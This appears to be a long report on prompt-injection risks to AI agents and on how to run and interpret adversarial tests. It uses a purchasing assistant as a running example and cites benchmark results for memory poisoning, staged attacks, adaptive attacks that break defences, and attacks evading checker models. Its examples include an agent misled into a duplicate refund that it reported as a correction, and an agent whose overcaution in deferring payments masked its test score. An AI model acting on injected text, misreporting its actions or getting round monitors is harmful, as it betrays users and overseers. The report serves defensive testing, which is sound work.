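| Full history in the context window | As much recent history as fits | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The last row describes an assistant with no separate memory store. An assistant that keeps months of conversation in a long context window also keeps everything an attacker has put there.

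On Gemini, the attack's success rate did not decline steadily as the number of intervening sessions rose from 0 to 100. Individual figures are uncertain because the order of the harmless sessions affected the results. When Das and colleagues shuffled that order 20 times for the full-history version, the attack succeeded in every case in 14 runs and much less often in the other six.

Planted memories also bypass some existing defences. The software usually inserts memories into the system prompt, so a model trained to distrust tool results may still give a planted memory the same authority as the deployer's instructions. With searchable kinds of memory, users have no list in which they might notice a planted entry.

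The attack works only if the assistant stores the instruction, retrieves it at the right moment and acts on it. Das and colleagues tried to block storage by saving only what the user typed. On Gemini, this cut the attack's success rate to between 5 and 10 per cent for the three kinds of memory where it was possible. But it also made the assistant worse at recalling its own suggestions. With the searchable record, its success rate at this fell from 95 to 25 per cent. A stricter rule on data flow stopped every attack but also prevented the assistant from replying to email it had just read.

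A bid that the pump company's assistant read in March could plant a memory that influenced a comparison in June. An investigator who looked only at the June documents would find nothing wrong with them.

### Attacks in stages

An attacker can also spread an attack over several steps within a task, so that each step seems to follow reasonably from the last. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including workplaces and online shops. The user is the attacker in two of its five attack types. In the other three, an outsider plants text that gradually changes the agent's goal, adds the attacker's own task, or enters the agent's memory.

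An attacker can add a task by inventing intermediate steps that connect it to the user's request. For instance, an agent adding an event to a calendar has no reason to email a stranger, but it may do so if planted text first gives it a reason to search the mailbox. Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with a single message that directly tells the agent to do the attacker's task first.

| Model | Single message | Staged attack |
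|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The staged attack did better than the single message on four models, about equally well on Gemini and no better on Claude. Some of the gain may have come from adaptation, because a program adjusted the staged attack to the agent's responses while the single message stayed fixed. Allowing more steps raised the success rate more than allowing more revisions did on GPT-4o and Qwen 3, the only models on which this was tested.

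Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every injected task, but planted memories succeeded in 38.8 per cent of cases, so a company that tested the model only with injected tasks would have missed this weakness. Jiang and colleagues disguised the memories as the user's preferences and spread them over several harmless-looking items, such as emails and product descriptions.

AgentLAB uses simulated environments, whereas *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the real products Claude Code and Codex, running on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The agents had ordinary office tasks, such as handling orders or analysing financial data. An automated system studied a complete normal run of each task, then designed text to suit it. This text was planted through one of six routes: tool descriptions, tool results, memory, existing files, new files, and "skills", which are reusable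 instructions for particular kinds of work. The attacker could not change anything once a run had started.

In one attack, an agent was reconciling refunds for an online shop. After it correctly issued one refund, the payment system's response included an extra note falsely claiming that an earlier refund to another customer had never arrived. The agent confirmed the order, amount and recipient against the shop's genuine records, but it did not confirm that the money was missing. It paid that customer a second time, at a cost of $3,612.59, and listed the payment as a correction in its otherwise complete final report.

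After human review, the researchers kept 240 confirmed attacks on Claude Code and 239 on Codex. They required each attack to have at least two connected steps, and 87 per cent had three or more. In 81 per cent of the attacks, the agent still delivered everything the user had asked for, so a user who looked only at the finished work might have noticed nothing. The researchers selected attacks that had worked, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

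Liu and colleagues then asked whether a second model could stop the harmful step. Their check runs just before an agent sends a message or changes something outside the conversation. It breaks the pending action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each value came from and what led the agent to choose it. The check allows the agent to use data from an outside source, but blocks the action if the source effectively determined a choice that the user's request did not leave to that source, or if other evidence contradicts the source.

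The researchers tested the method on 3,112 recorded actions, of which 1,140 advanced an attack. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the checking model, it caught 86 per cent of the harmful actions by each agent, Claude Code and Codex. It wrongly blocked 6 per cent of Claude Code's other actions and 8 per cent of Codex's. The best competing method with the same model caught less than half of the harmful actions and blocked more of the legitimate ones.

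Harmless runs averaged 2.6 checked actions on Claude Code and 3.7 on Codex. Even at these false-block rates, the check would stop about 15 per cent of harmless tasks on Claude Code and 25 per cent on Codex at least once, if errors were independent. The researchers did not test attacks aimed at the checking model itself, which reads the same planted text as the agent.

### Do longer tasks favour the attacker?

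An attack with more steps can also fail in more places. Zhao and colleagues point out that when an attacker spreads an instruction over many stages, the agent has to encounter the parts in the right order and carry each one forward. If it skips a step or makes a mistake, the attack may fail. If each step independently goes as the attacker planned with the same probability p, an attack of k steps succeeds with probability p^k.

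| Steps | p = 80% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |

An attacker who can correct the agent along the way moves towards the right-hand column. Zhao and colleagues' ECLIPSE attack does this by changing tool descriptions and sending corrective messages through the tools when the agent strays from the attacker's plan. It succeeded in up to 96.7 per cent of cases without a defence and 69.2 per cent with a common safety filter, on a benchmark where nearly every task took at least five tool calls. But the attacker in this test was also the user and controlled the tools' output, whereas a supplier who can only submit a bid cannot correct the agent this way.

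A supplier can try repeatedly. If an injected instruction has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding in each of 20 tasks, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). A memory that is successfully planted once offers similar repeated chances.

The experiments indicate that agents give an attacker more opportunities when they read more sources and remember more, and that staging an attack makes it more effective against some models. None of the studies ran the same attack in otherwise identical tasks of different lengths, so they do not show that length itself favours the attacker.

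Defenders have an advantage at the last step of an attack, because most thefts and unauthorised payments require a tool call that software can inspect. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to check where sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, came from. AgentLAB's long attacks failed against these rules, which apply regardless of how many steps came before. But *ROPE* assumed that tool descriptions were honest and excluded harm done through the agent's answer alone. Its rules could stop the purchasing assistant from emailing a contract to a stranger, but not from recommending the wrong bid.

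## How is an adversarial test run, and what does its score mean?

The pump company tests its purchasing assistant on a copy with made-up contracts and a mail server that delivers nothing to the outside world. A tester plants instructions in the material the assistant reads, gives it ordinary purchasing work and records what it does. The score depends on who the attacker is supposed to be, what counts as a success and how many attempts the attacker gets, so the tester decides these first.

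### The attacker and the forbidden outcomes

The tester writes down who might attack, what the attacker controls and which outcomes must not happen. For each outcome, the tester also notes where to look for evidence of it.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What must not happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier | The text of one bid | A past contract goes to an outside address | The mail server's log |
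| A supplier | The text of one bid | That bid moves up the shortlist | The shortlist from the same task without the injected text |
| The maker of a connector | A tool's description and results | Emails go to an extra recipient | The mail server's log |
| An employee | The whole request | The assistant forges an invoice | The files it has created |

The tester also decides how much the attacker knows. A real supplier cannot see the assistant's standing instructions or its answers, but it could practise on an assistant built from the same commercial model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They attacked a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. MELON treats any tool call that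 appears in both runs as a sign of injection. On one model, the attack succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

### AgentDojo, a static benchmark

The company could model its cases on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used public benchmark for injections against agents. It has four simulated environments: an office suite, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the office suite, with 40 tasks and 6 goals, produced 240 of the original 629 cases.

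*SecOPD* (2026) used a later version with 949 cases, 560 of them from the office suite. That suite's share has grown from 38 to 59 per cent, so an overall score from the later version depends more on office work than a score from the original does.

Each environment has marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the software inserts the attacker's text there. The agent works through the user's task, which can take up to 18 tool calls. A short program then examines the agent's output and compares the environment before and after, for example to see whether money has moved. Three figures come out of this:

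- utility without an attack, the share of user tasks the agent completes
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- the attack success rate

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot complete the task when asked directly, its failure to complete it under attack is not evidence that it resisted the attack.

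Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add new attacks to their AgentDojo framework, but many later studies ran only the fixed set that comes with it. The standard attack is a message telling the model to complete the attacker's task before the user's. Its success rate depended on small details of the message. In 2024, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 per cent of cases when it addressed both the user and the model by name, but in only 23.2 per cent when it left the model unnamed and got the user's name wrong.

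### Building cases that resemble the product

AgentDojo's cases contain at most about 7,000 tokens of data and 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions, while the purchasing assistant's prompt has about 460,000 tokens. Since some defences that work on short texts fail on long ones, the company needs test cases as long as its own prompts, with the injected text at the beginning, middle and end.

An adversarial test also needs cases for each place where an attacker's text can enter the prompt. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models identical injected text in two places, the result of a tool call and the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8 per cent of cases when the text was in the result and 74.6 per cent when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9 per cent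 for the result and 6.8 per cent for the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was, so a company that tested only tool results could easily choose the less suitable model. For the median model, testing descriptions as well raised the highest rate found by only 1.4 percentage points, but a company cannot know beforehand whether its model is an exception.

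The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a system for generating new attacks on AgentDojo's tasks. In the banking environment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, these attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases when the request left the most for the agent to decide and 13.9 per cent when it specified everything. The groups were small, but the other environments mostly showed the same pattern. An employee who writes "deal with these bids" gives an attacker more opportunity than one who names the contract, the criteria and the recipients, so the test should include both kinds of request.

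### From static to adaptive attacks

The tester runs static attacks first, because they take little effort and a system that fails them needs work before the tester tries stronger ones. A good score at this stage is little evidence that the system can resist a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time. Some of these defences add wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some add a detector to the system, and two plant a hidden check that an injection should disrupt.

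For the tests on AgentDojo, a language model wrote the attacks. It received earlier attempts, the agent's responses and a second model's score from 1 to 10, then proposed eight new versions. The software tried these on the agent, kept the promising ones and repeated the process, up to 800 attempts per case. The score was used because a plain "failed" would not show the attacking model which attempt came closest. Many successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step that had to come before the user's task.

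The table shows results for three models on 80 of AgentDojo's cases. Spotlighting puts markers in the prompt to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. PIGuard is a detector, and MetaSecAlign 70B is the larger version of the injection-resistant model tested earlier on long documents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | MetaSecAlign 70B, static | MetaSecAlign 70B, adaptive |
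|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 4% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 64% |

Nasr and colleagues write that attack success rates against both prompt-based defences rose from as low as 1 per cent with static attacks to more than 95 per cent with adaptive ones. This is roughly true for every model they tested except GPT-5 Mini, where the adaptive rates were 47 and 69 per cent. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not try it.

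The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A company that tested spotlighting on this model with static attacks would have recorded a perfect score without learning whether spotlighting helped. A difference appeared only under the adaptive attack, which succeeded 75 per cent of the time without spotlighting and 47 per cent with it.

The US government had found a similar gap earlier. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they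 had set aside, which shows whether an attack works beyond the tasks used to develop it. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the testers had not used during development.

A test report should also name the attacker, because a weak adaptive attack can be as misleading as a static one. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every case when Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, but in only 87 per cent of cases when they used Argon itself.

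### Human attackers

People find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of their automated search on the 29 cases that both tried. At least one participant succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each case while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

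A company can report the results of a human test in two very different ways. In one case with GPT-5 Mini and prompt sandwiching, only about 0.2 per cent of submissions succeeded. The company could report an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent, or it could report that attackers broke the case. The second is more useful when an attacker can keep trying, because the success rate also falls when unskilled participants submit many hopeless attempts.

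A larger competition, run by the company Gray Swan, drew over 250,000 attempts from more than 400 people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they successfully attacked each of the 13 leading models at least once. Few deployers could organise a test this large. For the pump company, human testing might mean a few days' work by a specialist who has read a description of the assistant's defences.

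### Judging whether an attack succeeded

If the attacker's goal is to send a contract to an outside address, the tester should check the mail log to see whether it was sent. The assistant's account is unreliable, since it may claim to have sent an email it never sent, or leave out one it did. A second language model is also a risky judge, and Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using one because an injection that fools the assistant might also fool the judge.

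Even a check of the log needs an exact definition of success. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to a stranger. GPT-4o often did one but never both, so the attack scored zero. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a strict rate, which counts only attacks that achieve the complete goal with the correct details, and a relaxed rate, which also counts attempts at the harmful action. If the pump company's assistant sent a contract to a mistyped address, the attack would fail under the strict definition but count under the relaxed one, because the assistant still tried to send the contract to the attacker.

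Automatic checks can also be wrong. Nasr and colleagues found some errors in AgentDojo's verdicts during the competition and had people rule on appeals. In another of their experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating one string many times, which proved nothing about the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

Some outcomes, such as harmful advice or an unfair summary of a bid, don't show up in a log, and testers often use a language model to judge them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on the results of jailbreak attacks and found that, on average, the judges did no better than chance. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. With a judge that followed fixed rules, a jailbreak's measured success rate was 24 per cent against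 Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates for the same attack were 64 and 36 per cent. Fixed rules don't solve the problem, because a rule that searches for typical refusal phrases goes out of date when models start to refuse in other words (*When Scanners Lie*, 2026).

A judge's errors distort the score most when real successes are rare. Suppose 12 of 1,200 attacks succeed, and the judge recognises all of them but also reports 2 per cent of the failures as successes. It will report about 36 successes, of which about 24 are false. Many attempts per case make this worse. After 150 failed attempts at one case, the same judge has a 95 per cent chance of reporting at least one success, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes part of the reported strength of "best-of-N" attacks, which try many variations of a prompt,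 to judges' mistakes. A person should therefore read every reported success and a sample of the failures.

To check for a manipulated ranking, the tester can run the same comparison several times with and without the injected text and see whether the bid's position changes. The runs without it are needed because the bid may sometimes come first on its merits, and because models do not always give the same ranking twice.

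A report should give the results for each goal separately. CAISI's test included five goals, with an average success rate of 57 per cent. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. Data theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more harm than the email.

### Utility and false alarms

An assistant that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also needs to measure how much legitimate work the assistant completes. *AutoDojo* reports that, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adding PIGuard reduced the success rate of static attacks from under 10 per cent to zero, but the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. The generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2 per cent of cases.

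Excessive caution can also produce an attack success rate of zero. In *Render Before Reading*, injections never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the usual instructions. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off payments because the user's request lacked details. They then told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask questions, so that the test would measure resistance to the attacker.

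A test's design can distort the utility score. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injected text replaces the contents of the bill. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that no agent could then complete the task, however well it resisted the attack. Testers should therefore add injected text to a document and leave the original information in place.

The pump company can run old, harmless bids through the assistant, with its defences on and then off, and count the completed comparisons and false alarms each time. It should use full-length inputs, because the assistant may make more mistakes on long inputs even without an attacker.

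### Repeated attempts

The formula for false alarms in a document checked in pieces also applies to repeated attacks. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.95% |

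An assistant that resists 99 of every 100 attacks would therefore probably fail at least once against someone who could try 150 times. Real attempts differ from the formula in two opposite ways.

Repetition raises the success rate less than the formula predicts because cases differ in difficulty. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. With p at 57 per cent, the formula predicts almost exactly 100. Some goals must have had a much lower probability than the average, so even 25 attempts often failed. If half the cases had a success rate of 2 per cent per attempt and the other half could never succeed, the average would be 1 per cent. Making 150 attempts at each case would then break only 48 per cent of the cases, while the formula predicts 78.

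Repeated attempts are more effective when the attacker adapts, because each attempt draws on what the attacker learned from earlier ones. Static attacks on GPT-5 Mini had a success rate of zero, so the formula would predict no successes however many attempts were made, but the adaptive search reached a success rate of 75 per cent. The company therefore has to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly.

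A budget of 150 attempts per case is a reasonable start, because Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. But a stronger attacker may keep improving. Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 320 attempts, and the share of cases in which the attack failed against Argon fell from 87 per cent after 150 attempts to 66 per cent after 320.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the tester runs 100 independent trials and no attack succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing 100 failures in a row:

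(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

If no trial in a test succeeds, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The company would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 3 per cent, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

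Repeating a case adds less information than writing a new one. Suppose a tester runs 240 cases five times each and sees no success. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.25 per cent if all 1,200 runs are independent, but 1.25 per cent if each case always turns out the same way, because the tester then has only 240 observations.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. A supplier who thinks of a new approach is not drawing at random from the tester's collection, so failed static attacks, however many, put no upper limit on that supplier's chance of success. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can show a defence is broken but cannot prove it is robust. The pump company can therefore say that a named attacker, with a stated number of attempts and stated knowledge of the system, did not achieve any of the listed goals, but not that the assistant is secure.

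### What a test at full length costs

The company might test prompts of 4,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens, the last slightly longer than its usual prompt. Combining these four lengths with three positions for the injected text and 20 attacker goals gives 240 cases. One prompt of each length adds up to 676,000 tokens, so testing every position and goal five times at each length takes about 203 million input tokens.

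| Test | Runs | Input tokens | Cost at $4 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks, 5 repeats per case | 1,200 | 203 million | $811 |
| Adaptive attacks, 150 attempts per case | 36,000 | 6.1 billion | $24,336 |

The price of $4 per million tokens is an assumption. At the $5 that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6, the tests would cost $1,014 and $30,420. The 512,000-token prompts account for 76 per cent of the tokens, so a surcharge on long inputs would add a lot to the cost. Anthropic has dropped its surcharge, but if another developer charged double for these prompts, the cost of the static test would rise from $811 to $1,426.

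Many developers store recently processed text, which is called caching, and charge less when it is reused. The discount usually covers only the part of a prompt before the first change. If the injected text changes with every attempt, almost none of the prompt qualifies when that text is at the beginning, and nearly all of it qualifies when the text is at the end. Averaged over the three positions, about half the text would qualify. With a 90 per cent discount on that half, the adaptive test would cost about $13,400.

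The largest cost these sums leave out is repeated passes of the model within a run. An agent reads its whole prompt again after every tool call, so a task with six passes could cost up to six times as much, or $146,000 for the adaptive test before any discount. The tester can save money by starting each run just before the assistant reads the injected text and checking only its next action, as Kurakin and colleagues did. However, this would miss attacks that take several steps. The sums also leave out the model's output, the attacking model and the testers' pay.

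An adaptive attack stops when it succeeds, so a weak system costs less to test. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 attempts. The company would pay the full $24,336 if every attack failed. It could also run static attacks on all 240 cases and use adaptive attacks only for the most damaging goals. With 5 goals instead of 20, the adaptive test would cost about $6,100.

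### Fixing and testing again

When an attack succeeds, the company can change the prompt, add a detector or remove a permission, and then repeat the test. After the fix, both the old attack and new ones aimed at the same goal should fail. For example, MetaSecAlign's makers trained it on known attacks and reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, but an adaptive search raised this to 96 per cent. The company also needs to measure utility again, because the fix may have made the assistant refuse ordinary work.

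A new model, a changed prompt or an added connector can alter the results, even if the defences stay the same. The company can afford to repeat the static test after every such change. At one change a month, the static test would cost about $9,700 a year by the calculation above, compared with $292,000 for the full adaptive test. The company might therefore reserve adaptive testing for a new model or for a connector that gives the assistant access to new records or actions.

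Successful attacks from earlier rounds are useful for these repeat tests, but they become less useful over time. CAISI reports that in the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on robust ones. If the pump company moves to a more robust model, most of its old attacks will probably fail, and it will need new ones to find that model's weaknesses.

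## How well do the models of 2026 resist attack?

The leading models of 2026 resist almost all injected instructions that attackers wrote in advance and aimed at something unrelated to the user's task. They do much worse when an attacker can revise the text many times or wants an outcome close to what the user asked for. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models or protection for them.

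### Progress since the public competition

One baseline is the Gray Swan competition, in which participants successfully attacked all 13 models tested (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026). They made more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios, about 3 per cent of roughly 250,000 attempts. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the main results.

Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this figure from Google DeepMind's own safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. They do not give the number of attempts per scenario or say whether safeguards outside the model were on.

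The participants had written these attacks for other models, and nobody adapted them to the new ones. A rate below 1 per cent is therefore good evidence only that developers have dealt with the techniques used in the competition.

### What the developers report

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, include results from a benchmark by Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Attacks succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100.

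Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 5, released in July 2026. Prompt injection succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and in 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the previous model, the rates were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0 per cent, hardly better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8 per cent.

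An attacker with 15 attempts therefore did worse against Opus 5 than an attacker with one attempt had done against Opus 4.5. Gray Swan may have changed its attacks between the two tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic, whose models came first in the comparison, also published it.

Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model itself. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the technology news site VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 31.5 per cent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them.

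Opus 4.8 is the newer model, so its higher rate without safeguards probably reflects a harder test. Sonnet 4.6's rate on that later test was higher still, at 50.7 per cent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This result is hard to interpret without knowing the safeguard setting, because safeguards changed the result for Opus 4.8 so much. Even if the scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

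Resistance also depends on the kind of product. VentureBeat describes tests of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in which all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

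OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks through connectors, and it gives a robustness score, where higher is better. A buyer cannot convert that score into any of Anthropic's figures.

### Stronger models make stronger attackers

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether models with good scores would also resist a more capable attacker. Their attacker was a group of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could try 20 versions of the injected text, for up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents left notes for their teammates and could look up the best attempts of every team. An attempt earned partial credit if it made the model call the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents could tell when they were getting closer.

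Each team also started with a written strategy and examples that had worked before. The researchers had collected these by attacking an older Gemini model and did not update them during the main tests.

The table shows the share of the 100 scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
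|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Differences of a few points mean little with 100 scenarios. For Gemini 3.6 Flash under attack from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the paper gives 11 per cent in one place and 17 in another.

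Argon was both the hardest model to attack and the best attacker. The researchers found that its agents moved to promising approaches sooner. The agents were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like a step the user's task depended on, and at rewording text that the target had treated as suspicious.

Argon had a perfect score against the weaker Flash models, but a model of equal ability could find weaknesses in it. These results suggest that attack and defence improve together. Kurakin and colleagues also compared five attacking models' success at injection with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Models that scored higher on ExploitBench were mostly better at injection too, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

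For now, attackers have less success against Argon when they rely on models they can download and run without a developer monitoring their use. Of these models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in only about 3 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in none.

An attacker that learns from each victim is more dangerous than the main table suggests. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash using a fixed list of strategies, Flash resisted in 34 per cent of scenarios at 150 attempts. When Argon started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked, Flash resisted in only 5 per cent. A supplier that sends bids to many companies could learn in a similar way if it could see which attempts worked.

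Attackers also did better when they could read the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon resisted in 92 per cent of scenarios when its reasoning was visible, compared with 100 per cent when it was hidden.

Some features of the study exaggerate the danger to a business. The attacker's goals were random and harmless, so a model that needlessly records someone's vital signs might still refuse to email a confidential contract. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful act. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they are a ransomware attack.

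In a smaller test, the researchers left on the Google safeguards that they had disabled for the main tests and used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 cases from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in six cases within 25 attempts. That rate is far lower than those in the table, but the safeguards may explain only part of the difference, because the attacker was also weaker, had fewer attempts and was given openly malicious goals.

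The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes Argon, the model that came first. They did not test any Claude or GPT model, so the results do not show that Argon is the most resistant model available.

### Injections found on real websites

Researchers usually invent the instructions they test, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took most of those in *BrowseSafe++* from live websites that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several members of the team work at Perplexity, an AI search company. The team kept the wording of each injection, replaced names and private details on the page around it, and obtained 32,187 attacked pages from live sites. Another 6,488 came from an earlier benchmark.

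This is a much larger collection of real attempts than Forcepoint's ten examples. It does not show how common injections are, because the researchers started from pages that a detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged.

They then tried the injections on seven models acting as browser agents, with 1,024 tasks for each model. The first attempt used the original text. If it failed, a second model examined the agent's actions and a third rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. A program checked the agent's answer and any changes the agent had made in a simulated environment.

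The last two columns divide the results after revision by the attacker's goal. In some tasks the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, while in others the attack had to make the agent change something, for example by sending a message.

| Agent | Original text | After revision | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
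| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

A model's resistance to the original injections is a poor guide to its resistance to revised ones. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections best, but revised ones succeeded against it twice as often as against Sonnet 5. The original injections succeeded against Kimi K2 at almost the same rate as against GPT-5.5, but the revised ones succeeded against Kimi K2 more often than against any other model.

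Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted attacks on their actions much better than attacks on their answers, although more than a quarter of the attacks on actions still worked on GPT-5.5. This offers some reassurance to a deployer that worries mainly about unauthorised emails or payments, but much less to one that relies on the agent's answers. An attack that makes the purchasing assistant compare six bids falsely could do more harm than one that makes it send an unauthorised email.

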